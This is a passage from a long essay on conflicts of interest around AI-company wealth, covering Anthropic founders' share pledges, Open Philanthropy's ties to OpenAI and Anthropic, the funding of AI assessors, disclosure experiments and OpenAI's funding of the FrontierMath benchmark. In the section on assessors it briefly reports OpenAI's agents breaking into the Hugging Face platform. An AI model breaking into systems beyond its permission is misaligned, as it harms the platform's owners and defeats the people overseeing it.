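Comparing the founders' philanthropic motive to greed is unfair in one respect, because wanting to save lives is also a reason to avoid building an AI system that could end them. A desire for personal wealth provides no such reason for caution. The founders have warned about the danger of AI more often than most of their competitors. But the money is easier to measure than the danger, so they could easily give it too much weight without noticing.

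The founders could do more to reduce their conflict of interest. If a founder irrevocably gave shares to a charity that sold them promptly, the founder would have no reason to care about the later price of those shares. A gift to a donor-advised fund that keeps the shares does less, because the fund's future grants still depend on Anthropic's success. The lockup on the founders' shares makes large early gifts difficult, so the conflict will be strongest while Anthropic makes some of its most important decisions.

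The Trust partly addresses this problem. Its members have no personal wealth or planned donations that depend on the share price, and they choose most of the directors. If they do their job well, Anthropic does not have to rely on the founders' motives. This safeguard would be stronger if the Trust had its full five members and if founders and staff could not overrule it.

The public filing also helps, because anyone who hears a founder argue against a regulation can now look up how many shares that founder owns and how easily the founder could revoke the pledge. This is far better than at OpenAI, where Brockman's stake became public only through sworn testimony. Regulators, customers and journalists can use the information, though ordinary shareholders can do little with it because the founders can outvote them.

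### Charities that hope for the money

The pledge also creates conflicts of interest for people who own no Anthropic shares. Suppose a charity with a budget of $5 million a year thinks it has a one in ten chance of a $20 million gift from someone at Anthropic. If publicly criticising the company would halve that chance, doing so would cost the charity an expected $1 million, a fifth of its annual budget. OpenAI's exit agreements silenced people with an explicit threat, but a charity might stay quiet about Anthropic without being threatened, and its donors may not even want it to.

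There is no documented case of a charity keeping quiet for this reason. Many charities are preparing for the money. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has arranged to supply many more mobile phones so it can reach more recipients. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press he had been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees and was trying to be "gentle and slow and respectful". But neither group has much reason to comment on AI companies anyway.

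The risk is greater for organisations that study AI. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and the experts best able to use that money are also best placed to say that Anthropic is doing harm. It has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Fortune reported in June that Anthropic would give at least 400 nonprofits $10,000 each, free use of Claude and the help of a paid fellow. The $10,000 grants are small, but a charity that builds its work around a free product may find it awkward to criticise the supplier.

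Gifts can also influence officials. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that at least one of Anthropic's co-founders would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children named after the president. The donation may do the children a lot of good, but it could also win goodwill from a government that regulates the donor's company. The pledge does not prevent founders from choosing causes partly for that reason.

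Seven founders and more than 2,000 employees will make their own choices about giving, so a charity that offends one donor can try another, which it couldn't do if one person controlled all the money. Shorb expects mid-sized donors to matter a lot for this reason, and says that charities connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, have learned not to rely on a single funder. They learned this when Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's main backers, went to prison for fraud. Anthropic's donors are more numerous, but most of their wealth is in the same shares, so a scandal that halved the share price would halve the value of nearly all their planned gifts at once.

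## Grantmakers and donors with ties to the companies they fund

Open Philanthropy, a major funder of research on AI risk, had close personal ties to Anthropic's founders years before they had fortunes to give away. The organisation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mostly distributes money that Dustin Moskovitz made as a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, founded it with Holden Karnofsky, who is now married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and works for the company. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes that Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff. It relies on Open Philanthropy to find and assess grants.

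### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with a bigger proposal. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board, oversee safety and governance work with one other director, and visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected this partnership to do more good than the money.

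The grant was still important to OpenAI. Brockman testified in 2026 that donors had given the nonprofit less than $150 million, so Open Philanthropy supplied more than a fifth of the total if it paid the grant in full.

The page has two sentences near the end under the heading "Relationship disclosures". Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

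The tie most relevant to the grant was through Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, at least two of whom worked for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its advisers' views when it judged OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to be the best candidates for a partnership. It disclosed the ties but did not state whether the advisers employed by OpenAI had advised on the grant or stayed out of the discussion.

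Critics in 2017 focused more on the size of the grant. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, a blog post from that year, argued that $30 million was too little to matter much to an organisation with $1 billion in pledges, so OpenAI must have wanted the endorsement of a respected funder. By the blogger's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Commenters compared it with the $500,000 that Open Philanthropy had given the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older AI safety group. One suspected the technical advisers of favouring a particular approach to safety, but the discussion did not address the engagement or the shared house.

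Those two sentences attracted more attention after the Amodeis left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Some readers then called the grant nepotism, while others credited Open Philanthropy for disclosing the ties at all.

Critics also asked whether the grant had sped up a company they now considered dangerous. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had checked the correspondence and spoken to Karnofsky thought that without the grant, OpenAI would have looked for new investors sooner or got more from its other donors. The commenter saw practically no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start. That is plainly right, since OpenAI was already more than a year old when it received the grant, but it doesn't show whether the grant sped up its work.

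Another commenter compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, at $1 million a draw and with a 1% chance of a breakthrough each time. On those numbers, $30 million gives a laboratory with no other money a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. For a laboratory that already has $100 million, the same $30 million raises the chance from 63% to 73%.

The benefit of the board seat is even harder to measure. *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* quotes a passage in which Karnofsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the seat let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. The commenter who had spoken to Karnofsky said that he encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that one director's influence is difficult to prove. Open Philanthropy had therefore justified what was then its largest AI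 safety grant by a benefit that was hard for outsiders to check.

### Ties that developed after the disclosure

The 2017 disclosure soon went out of date, because Daniela Amodei took a job at OpenAI and acquired a stake in it. Karnofsky's biography at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank he later joined, stated that he had financial exposure to both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and that Amodei left the company in late 2020. OpenAI did not grant profit units until about 2018 or 2019, so she almost certainly received hers while he was a director.

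In 2019, OpenAI had a rule that kept directors with financial stakes out of some votes. The published version did not mention spouses' stakes, so it did not clearly require Karnofsky to recuse himself, though he may have done so anyway.

Open Philanthropy did not update its public disclosure, because it had changed its practice. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that from August 2017, five months after it announced the OpenAI grant, the organisation generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures. It also removed most earlier ones from its website, keeping a few that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed to understand a grant. It said this was to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. It also argued that refusing every grant involving a personal connection would mean missing some of its best opportunities, since its investigators often know the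 people in their field.

Under the policy, staff instead disclose relationships to the people who approve grants. This can work well when a junior investigator has a friend at a small charity and a disinterested manager makes the decision. It would have been a weak safeguard in 2017, when anyone who questioned the OpenAI grant would have been opposing a plan to put their own boss on the board of OpenAI, where his future brother-in-law worked.

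### Karnofsky's move to Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky helped to run Open Philanthropy until July 2023, according to its current chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) wrote that he was leaving because he no longer did much grantmaking and people were confused about his role in funding decisions. He considered the confusion a particular problem because he was married to the president of a major AI company. But he stayed on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for a time, so the move did not fully separate him from the grantmaker.

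A reader asked Karnofsky whether influencing national policy made his conflict of interest worse, guessing that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if governments paused AI development. Karnofsky replied that his wife did not plan to sell all her shares. He said the decision was hers, the shares carried important voting rights, and he could not claim to be impartial about his wife's company even if she owned none of it. He called this "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away". He also said he would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares if it had any effect.

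The point about votes was reasonable in 2024 but is much weaker now that Anthropic's founders can give away nearly all their shares without losing their joint control of most shareholder votes. Karnofsky's third point is correct, since selling shares would not end a marriage. But a sale would end the family's interest in a stake now worth about $20 billion, which is a large part of what the reader was worried about.

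Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. Mathews and Goldman report that the company did not announce the appointment and confirmed it only after he updated his LinkedIn profile. He reports to co-founder Jared Kaplan and works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for managing the risks of powerful models. His employer's interests are now at least obvious to anyone who reads his work, but he also helps to write safety rules that could delay products on which most of his family's wealth depends.

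Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the Carnegie president who welcomed Karnofsky in 2024, later became a trustee and then an executive of Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith also went from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see his shares fall in value, but accepted that the shares might still distort his incentives. A reader asked why he would take shares at all if his job might involve concluding that a model was unsafe.

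Few organisations specialise in AI risk, so some people who worry about it are likely to move between them. But a grantmaker's employee who hopes to work at Anthropic one day has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even without owning shares in the company.

### Moskovitz's Anthropic stake

Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Coacci (2025) reports in Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* that Moskovitz and Tuna have moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a "nonprofit vehicle" that will reinvest the returns. Coacci does not give the date of the transfer, the name of the vehicle or the source of the valuation.

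The $500 million figure is hard to interpret without a date. Investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion in January 2025. If the stake was worth $500 million then, it was about 0.8% of the company. At the November 2026 offer price, that stake would be worth nearly $12 billion, less any dilution. The percentage would be larger if the transfer happened earlier and smaller if it happened later. It is also unclear whether the couple kept any Anthropic shares for themselves.

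The Washington Examiner connects Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic to Open Philanthropy's grants for AI policy. Between 2019 and 2021, Open Philanthropy gave $97 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, almost all of the centre's funding. One of the centre's staff later worked on AI policy for the Biden administration. The timing weakens the suggestion that these grants served Moskovitz's investment, because Anthropic did not exist in 2019 and its founders did not leave OpenAI until late 2020. Criticism of any grants made after he invested would be fairer, but it would still need evidence that the centre favoured Anthropic or that Open Philanthropy wanted it to.

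Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* is stricter than the 2017 arrangements in some ways. Grant investigators must list relevant relationships and financial interests, including family, close friends and former employers, and update the list at least once a year. Lawyers review the list and can require an independent reviewer or make the investigator step aside. The policy bans staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list. It also discourages them from joining the boards of grantees, whereas a board seat was the main purpose of the OpenAI grant.

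The public summary covers Coefficient's "team members", who must disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they cannot politely decline. It does not discuss donors' investments, including the main donors' stake in Anthropic, a leading AI company. Recusal would not help much, since every investigator depends on the same donors. Coefficient could instead publish the size of the stake and who controls it, and ask outsiders to review grants that could affect Anthropic.

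### Tallinn's investment and later doubts

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from the sale of Skype, led the same $124 million round, according to Anthropic's announcement. He had previously backed DeepMind and served on its board. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* reports that by 2023 he had put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, and that he invested in AI because he thought it was a threat. "My philosophy has been that I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said.

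This works only if the company needs the caring investor's money or the investor gets some influence in return. Both conditions can hold in a first round. Tallinn did not take a board seat himself but argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser joined Anthropic's board and so helped oversee a company in which Open Philanthropy's main donor had invested. He later resigned, saying the seat conflicted with his policy work at Open Philanthropy.

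The influence of Tallinn's money did not last. Anthropic has since raised $141 billion, and the whole first round was less than 0.1% of that. Amazon, Google and many others supplied the rest, so Tallinn displaced very little money from indifferent investors in the long run.

A separate argument for investing is financial. Anthropic's founders were well known and could probably have found other backers, so refusing to invest would probably not have stopped them. An investor concerned about AI safety can spend the profits on safety work, and those profits will be largest if AI advances quickly, which is when the work is most urgent. But shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the money may arrive too late if progress is very fast. Backing from an investor known for caution also makes the company seem more cautious, which may help it recruit researchers who would otherwise have stayed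 away.

Tallinn had doubts from the beginning. He welcomed a laboratory focused on safety but told Semafor that "this is proliferation", because one more competitor could make everyone go faster. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded, organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research, and he was disappointed that Anthropic did not sign it. Anthropic said its policy was not to sign petitions. "Plan A failed," Tallinn said. He still considered Anthropic far more careful than its rivals, but was not sure that anyone should be building such systems.

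By then Tallinn wanted governments to limit the computing power companies may use to train new models. Such a limit would probably have reduced the value of his own shares, so his stake had not stopped him from criticising the company or supporting rules against its interests. This is good evidence about Tallinn, but weaker evidence about people who depend on him for money, or about investors who are less rich and less outspoken.

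### What changes when a charity owns the shares

A donor whose shares create a conflict of interest may give them to a foundation, as Moskovitz and Tuna reportedly did. The table covers a donor who runs the foundation that receives the shares.

| Stage | Who gains if the price rises | Who votes | Who can still be influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The donor owns the shares | The donor | The donor | The donor and people hoping for gifts |
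| The foundation owns the shares | The causes it supports | Whoever runs the foundation, here the donor | The donor, the foundation's staff and its grantees |
| The foundation sells the shares and buys other assets | The buyer | The buyer | People with other ties to the company |

The gift removes the donor's private profit because the ban on private inurement prevents the foundation from passing the money back. The gift is more binding than the pledge by Anthropic's founders, which they can revoke. But a donor who cares about the foundation's work will still want the share price to rise.

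The donor may also keep the votes in practice. This no longer matters much at Anthropic, because the founders' special share lets them outvote everyone else on most questions, but it could matter a great deal in a company without such a share.

The gift also creates a conflict of interest for the foundation's staff. A fall in the share price, which hurt only the donor before the transfer, now reduces the budget for the programmes staff run, so an employee asked to fund a critic of the company has a reason to hesitate.

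The strength of that reason depends on what else the foundation owns. Suppose it has $10 billion in other assets and receives $500 million of Anthropic shares. If the share price halves, the foundation loses about 2% of its assets, which few employees would notice. If the shares first grow to $12 billion and then halve, it loses 27%. The conflict of interest can therefore become much larger without anyone making a decision. Selling early prevents this but gives up any later gains, which a foundation that expects AI companies to become enormously valuable will find hard to accept.

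Grantees can have the same problem indirectly, through their donors. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* lists Kanika Bahl, head of the global health charity Evidence Action, among the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust at the time. Coacci reports that Moskovitz and Tuna have given Evidence Action at least $200 million. Trustees cannot own Anthropic shares, but Bahl's charity relied on donors who had invested in the company. Bahl has since left the Trust, and there is no evidence that the connection affected her decisions.

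### Assessors that depend on AI wealth

The problem is most serious for groups that assess AI companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. Berger, Coefficient's CEO, told him that such organisations would clearly not exist without philanthropy.

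TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". It draws on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's founders and staff hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they give away 10% a year, their annual donations would be $37 billion. If AI shares fall by half, those donations would drop to $18.5 billion, and the groups that check AI companies may have to lay off staff just as struggling companies are tempted to cut safety spending.

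TNW's description fits the near future better than the present, because most of the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient has given away came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. But Facebook's parent company, Meta, also develops AI, so the value of any Meta shares the couple still hold may rise and fall with the rest of the industry.

A financial tie can also give an assessor a reason to be harsh rather than lenient, as in the Hugging Face case. Redwood was investigating OpenAI with support from a grantmaker whose main donors had invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. Nobody has produced evidence that this tie made Redwood harsher, but OpenAI could use it to dismiss findings it disliked.

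Anthropic will soon face the same question about its own reviewers. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) reports that the company's February 2026 safety policy recommends outside reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best suited to do the reviews. A nonprofit that owns no Anthropic shares could still get most of its income from people who own them.

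Donors can shape the field without pressuring anyone. Suppose ten groups study AI risk, and five of them think companies like Anthropic should stop work altogether. Donors who made their money at Anthropic will mostly support the other five, because they sincerely agree with them. Ten years later, those five employ most of the experts, each of whom may be honest. Transformer calls this a risk of "group think".

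Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has made the stronger accusation that Coefficient refuses to fund her group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. The refusal alone is poor evidence for this, since a grantmaker may doubt that a campaign will work. But outsiders cannot easily distinguish the two motives when the funder has so many ties to the company.

### More donors, recusal and refusal

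Berger replied to Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He said that Coefficient did not have the same personal stake as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it shares notes with OpenAI's nonprofit. He is right that Coefficient is much older than Anthropic and gets most of its money from other sources. It also spends heavily on global health and farm animals, which are unrelated to Anthropic. But its main donors invested in Anthropic and one of its founders works there, so it is not neutral.

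He also defended philanthropy's role by comparing it with the alternatives. He said that companies should not regulate themselves and that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff. This is a strong argument for funding assessors now, even with money from imperfect sources, because the likely alternative is often no outside assessment, but it is a weaker argument for keeping the current funding arrangements.

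Coefficient agrees that AI safety needs more funders. In an October 2025 post, it said that it supplied too large a share of the money and wanted others to correct its blind spots. The next month it began offering its services to other major donors (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025). More donors would make an assessor less afraid of offending any one of them. But many of the new donors who care most about AI safety are Anthropic employees. If their money replaces Moskovitz's, assessors will have more funders but depend more heavily on AI companies' share prices.

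An assessor funded by donors from competing companies, such as OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's staff, would have less reason to favour either company. This mix of donors would not reduce bias towards the industry, because both groups lose if a government stops AI development. A long grant paid in advance, such as three years of funding, would let an assessor publish an unwelcome report or survive a fall in AI shares without immediately cutting its staff.

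Recusal works best when only one person at the assessing organisation has a conflict. If a researcher is married to an Anthropic employee, a colleague can evaluate Anthropic's models instead. Recusal fails when everyone at the organisation depends on the same donor, as at Coefficient.

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no donations from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It added that it has generally been stricter than this in practice, and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies, while MIRI, FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety have not published policies on donations from those companies' staff.

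Refusing the money is the most thorough of these remedies, but few groups can afford to turn down everyone with a stake. METR's stated rule does not cover foundations that own AI shares, or ordinary employees who have no dealings with METR. A rule that covered both might exclude most of the people willing to pay for this work.

Transformer faces this problem too. Its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, accepts no donations from leading AI companies or their employees, but Coefficient is Transformer's primary funder. The article on Anthropic's donors disclosed this near the beginning and later praised Coefficient for being open about its outsized influence. Readers could take the funding into account when reading the praise, but they could not know how much to discount it.

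## What disclosure does to trust: experiments and the Epoch AI case

Altman thinks people would trust him more if he owned an ordinary stake in OpenAI. Disclosure can have three effects, which people often confuse. It can increase an audience's trust in the speaker, help the audience rely on good advice and discount bad advice by about the right amount, or improve the speaker's conduct. Each effect can occur without the others. If an honest founder discloses a stake and the audience stops believing a true statement, the audience trusts the founder less and judges the statement less accurately, but the founder's conduct has not changed.

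Psychologists and economists have tested all three effects, mainly on doctors and on people who give or receive advice. The strongest evidence is that disclosure improves conduct, but only when people can give up their conflict of interest. When they cannot, disclosure often makes their advice worse.

### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, ran the best-known experiment. They divided 147 Carnegie Mellon University students into advisers and estimators. Advisers examined a jar of coins closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's written suggestion and guessed the value. Estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. The six jars used in the experiment held $18.16 on average.

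Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest had a conflict of interest, because they earned up to $5.50 if the estimator guessed too high. For some of these advisers, a note under the suggestion told the estimator about the conflict, and the adviser knew that it would. Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages:

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
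|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per jar | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators guessed $3.35 below the advice when they didn't know about the conflict of interest and $6.02 below it when they did. This larger discount offset $2.67 of the extra $4, so about a third of the added exaggeration remained in their estimates.

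Under disclosure, individual guesses were further from the truth than before, although their average was almost exactly right. Estimators knew they should discount the advice but not by how much, so some probably corrected too much and others too little.

The increase in error was statistically significant, but the fall in estimators' earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold. The task was also flawed because people tended to undervalue the jars, which made advice from someone with a hidden conflict about as accurate as honest advice.

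A second experiment, with 261 people, avoided this problem by using four houses near the university that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict of interest suggested prices of about $204,000. Those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,000. Estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly, but they again had more exaggeration to correct.

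Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two reasons why advisers behave this way. In strategic exaggeration, advisers inflate their estimates because they expect listeners to discount them. In moral licensing, advisers feel free to mislead someone who has been warned about the conflict of interest.

A number can influence listeners even when they distrust its source. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high. The students' answers shifted strongly towards the figures they saw, and the warnings made no significant difference.

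### Reputation and second opinions

Estimators in the coin-jar experiment could not choose their adviser, so the advisers had no reputation to protect, as most real advisers do. Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, added reputations. Their 72 participants played as experts, who valued two jars from photographs, or as investors, who picked an expert and then a jar. An expert earned 75 cents whenever an investor chose them, and 50 cents more if the investor took Jar A. Investors rated the experts out of five stars, and an extra star made an expert much more likely to be chosen next time.

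Experts did not favour Jar A when the bonus was secret, but when investors knew about it, experts valued the same jar 52 cents higher as Jar A than as Jar B. That is only about 3% of a typical jar's value, and the result was marginal in the strictest analysis. Investors who knew about the bonus did not protect themselves, since for any given pair of valuations they were about ten percentage points more likely to take Jar A than investors who did not know.

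Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, repeated the estimators' half of the coin-jar experiment online, using the average advice from the original. The estimators' guesses differed from what honest advisers had privately thought the jars were worth by $3.56 with unbiased advice, $4.85 with a hidden conflict and $6.49 with a disclosed one. Robertson took the advisers' extra exaggeration from the earlier results, so the study supports only the finding about estimators.

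Robertson also found that disclosure helped people who had a second, unbiased adviser, presumably because they then knew whom to believe. Cain and colleagues found the same in 2011 when they presented biased and unbiased advice side by side. But people were poor judges of when they needed an unbiased opinion, so they may not look for one themselves. Some advisers with a conflict of interest still give honest advice, and disclosure can then lead listeners away from the right answer.

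### Doctors and drug trials

Unlike the estimators, a doctor reading a report of a drug trial can see how the researchers reached their result. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, tested how doctors weigh that information against the name of the funder. They approached 503 specialists in internal medicine, and 269 judged summaries of trials of three invented drugs. Each summary described a trial of high, medium or low rigour, based on features such as size, length and how many patients dropped out. Each also carried one of three randomly assigned funding disclosures, including one naming the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government agency, and one naming a drug company.

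The doctors recognised good methods and were more willing to prescribe a drug after a rigorous trial. They were less willing when a company had funded the trial, and NEJM Clinician reports that they had the most confidence in NIH-funded trials. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that doctors discounted company-funded trials by a similar amount whether the trials were strong or weak.

Company funding clearly reduced doctors' trust in trials, but it is debatable whether their trust became better placed. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) quotes the researchers' view that a trial's rigour should matter more than its funder. A doctor who disregards a large, careful trial may deny patients a useful drug. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), on the blog site of the New England Journal of Medicine, which published the study, defended the doctors' scepticism. Doctors may be right to trust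 even rigorous trials somewhat less when a company funds them, because drug companies have been caught reporting favourable results selectively, and nobody can detect this from a summary of one trial. But good methods leave a sponsor less room to influence the result, so company funding should reduce trust in a strong trial less than in a weak one.

Other experiments found little or no effect. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial with French general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosure greatly changed their confidence in a trial's conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists judged an invented drug trial about equally credible whether or not they read that a company had funded it. Their own industry ties seemed to matter more, as psychiatrists who received visits from drug company representatives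 or money from a drug company found the trial more credible than their colleagues did.

The type of interest may matter too. In an experiment Robertson describes, people were less willing to join a hypothetical medical study if the researchers owned shares in a company that could benefit than if the researchers received a fee for each patient or disclosed no conflict. This is a reason to doubt Altman's view, since a visible stake can put people off.

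### Less trust but more compliance

Unlike the coin-jar experiment, *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) required listeners who rejected advice to do so to the adviser's face. The researchers paired strangers, many of them in a truck parked in Pittsburgh, and had one advise the other on which of two dice games to play for prizes. Game A was clearly better, and 98% of people without an adviser preferred it. Advisers with a conflict of interest received a reward only if the other person chose Game B. Those who had to disclose this wrote it on the advice form.

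The table shows how many people chose the worse game when the adviser had a conflict:

| Experiment | People | Hidden conflict | Adviser disclosed it | Researchers disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 240 | 42% | 76% | |
| Larger prizes | 124 | 30% | 75% | |
| Disclosure by the researchers | 144 | | 75% | 53% |
| Adviser aware or unaware of the disclosure | 252 | | 77% | 60% if aware, 43% if not |
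| Choice made in private | About half of 278 | 12% | 42% | |

When advisers disclosed their conflict of interest, people trusted the advice less but followed it more. In the basic version, people advised to choose Game B gave lower ratings for how far the adviser had put their interests first, with the average falling from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale. Their discomfort about refusing rose from 2.57 to 3.14. The disclosure had told them that refusing would deprive the person in front of them of a prize, so they also felt pressure to do the adviser a favour.

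Privacy reduced the pressure. In the last experiment, some people chose in front of the adviser and could change their minds after the adviser left. Among those who heard a disclosure, 71% at first chose Game B, but only 41% stayed with it.

These favours cost people little, since the top prize was a $50 voucher, and people might resist harder if a bad choice could cost them their savings. But Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) found in *Insinuation Anxiety* a related pressure that does not depend on generosity. After a disclosure, people worried that rejecting the advice would look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty.

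Disclosure can also increase trust when readers mistake it for a sign of expertise. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that this could make a blogger more persuasive, though less so when readers thought carefully about what the disclosure meant. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, reviews both effects and argues for moving from revealing conflicts of interest to resolving them.

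### When advisers can give up the conflict

In the experiments described so far, advisers could not avoid their conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, also tested advisers who could. An adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and knew how many were filled in, while the other person saw only nine of the dots and had to guess how many of the 900 were filled in. In a first experiment, with 97 pairs, advisers were paid if the other person guessed high and could not opt out of this arrangement. Their advice was 29 dots too high on average when the conflict was hidden and 92 too high when they had to disclose it, a pattern similar to that in the coin-jar experiment.

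In the second experiment, 101 advisers chose between earning $5 if the other person guessed accurately and $10 if the guess was at least 100 dots too high. The share who chose the conflict of interest was 63% when nobody would know and 33% when they had to disclose their choice. With disclosure, the average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to eight, and the share of people who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%.

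A third experiment, with 248 advisers, compared compulsory disclosure with a free choice about whether to disclose:

| | No disclosure | Compulsory | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 39% | 16% | 24% |
| Exaggeration by those who accepted it | 144 dots | 146 dots | 136 dots |
| People who guessed correctly | 30% | 51% | 52% |

Disclosure improved the advice because fewer advisers accepted the conflict of interest. Those who accepted it exaggerated about as much as they did without disclosure. Voluntary disclosure worked nearly as well as compulsory disclosure, but only in a setting where listeners learned that an adviser had chosen to stay silent. Every adviser who refused the conflict chose to say so.

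This experiment also gives the clearest example of disclosure helping people place their trust better. When disclosure was compulsory, people rated their trust in the advice at 3.91 out of five if the adviser had turned down the conflict of interest and 2.86 if the adviser had not. Without disclosure, the ratings were 3.51 and 3.34, so people could hardly tell the two kinds of adviser apart.

Sah and Loewenstein expected disclosure to deter large gifts more than small ones, because a large gift does more damage to a doctor's reputation than a free pen. But Deck and Tracy cite research on US states that publish drug companies' payments to doctors, where payments fell among doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose among those who had accepted more. Disclosure seems to have deterred the doctors with the least to lose by refusing. A disclosure law in Massachusetts also reduced prescriptions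 of several types of drug, both branded and generic. Whether that was good for patients depends on how many of them needed the drugs.

### FrontierMath: what OpenAI paid for and could see

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, created it in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems. OpenAI could see the problems and the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was keeping back for independent tests.

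Epoch's statement does not give the price. A reader replying to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that the project cost between $400,000 and $2 million.

More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for the benchmark. Epoch had them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email the problems, so that AI companies could not train models on the material. The post's author, an Epoch contractor, believed that most contributors therefore expected only Epoch to see the problems. Epoch told some contributors that an AI laboratory was paying, without naming it, and told others nothing about the funding.

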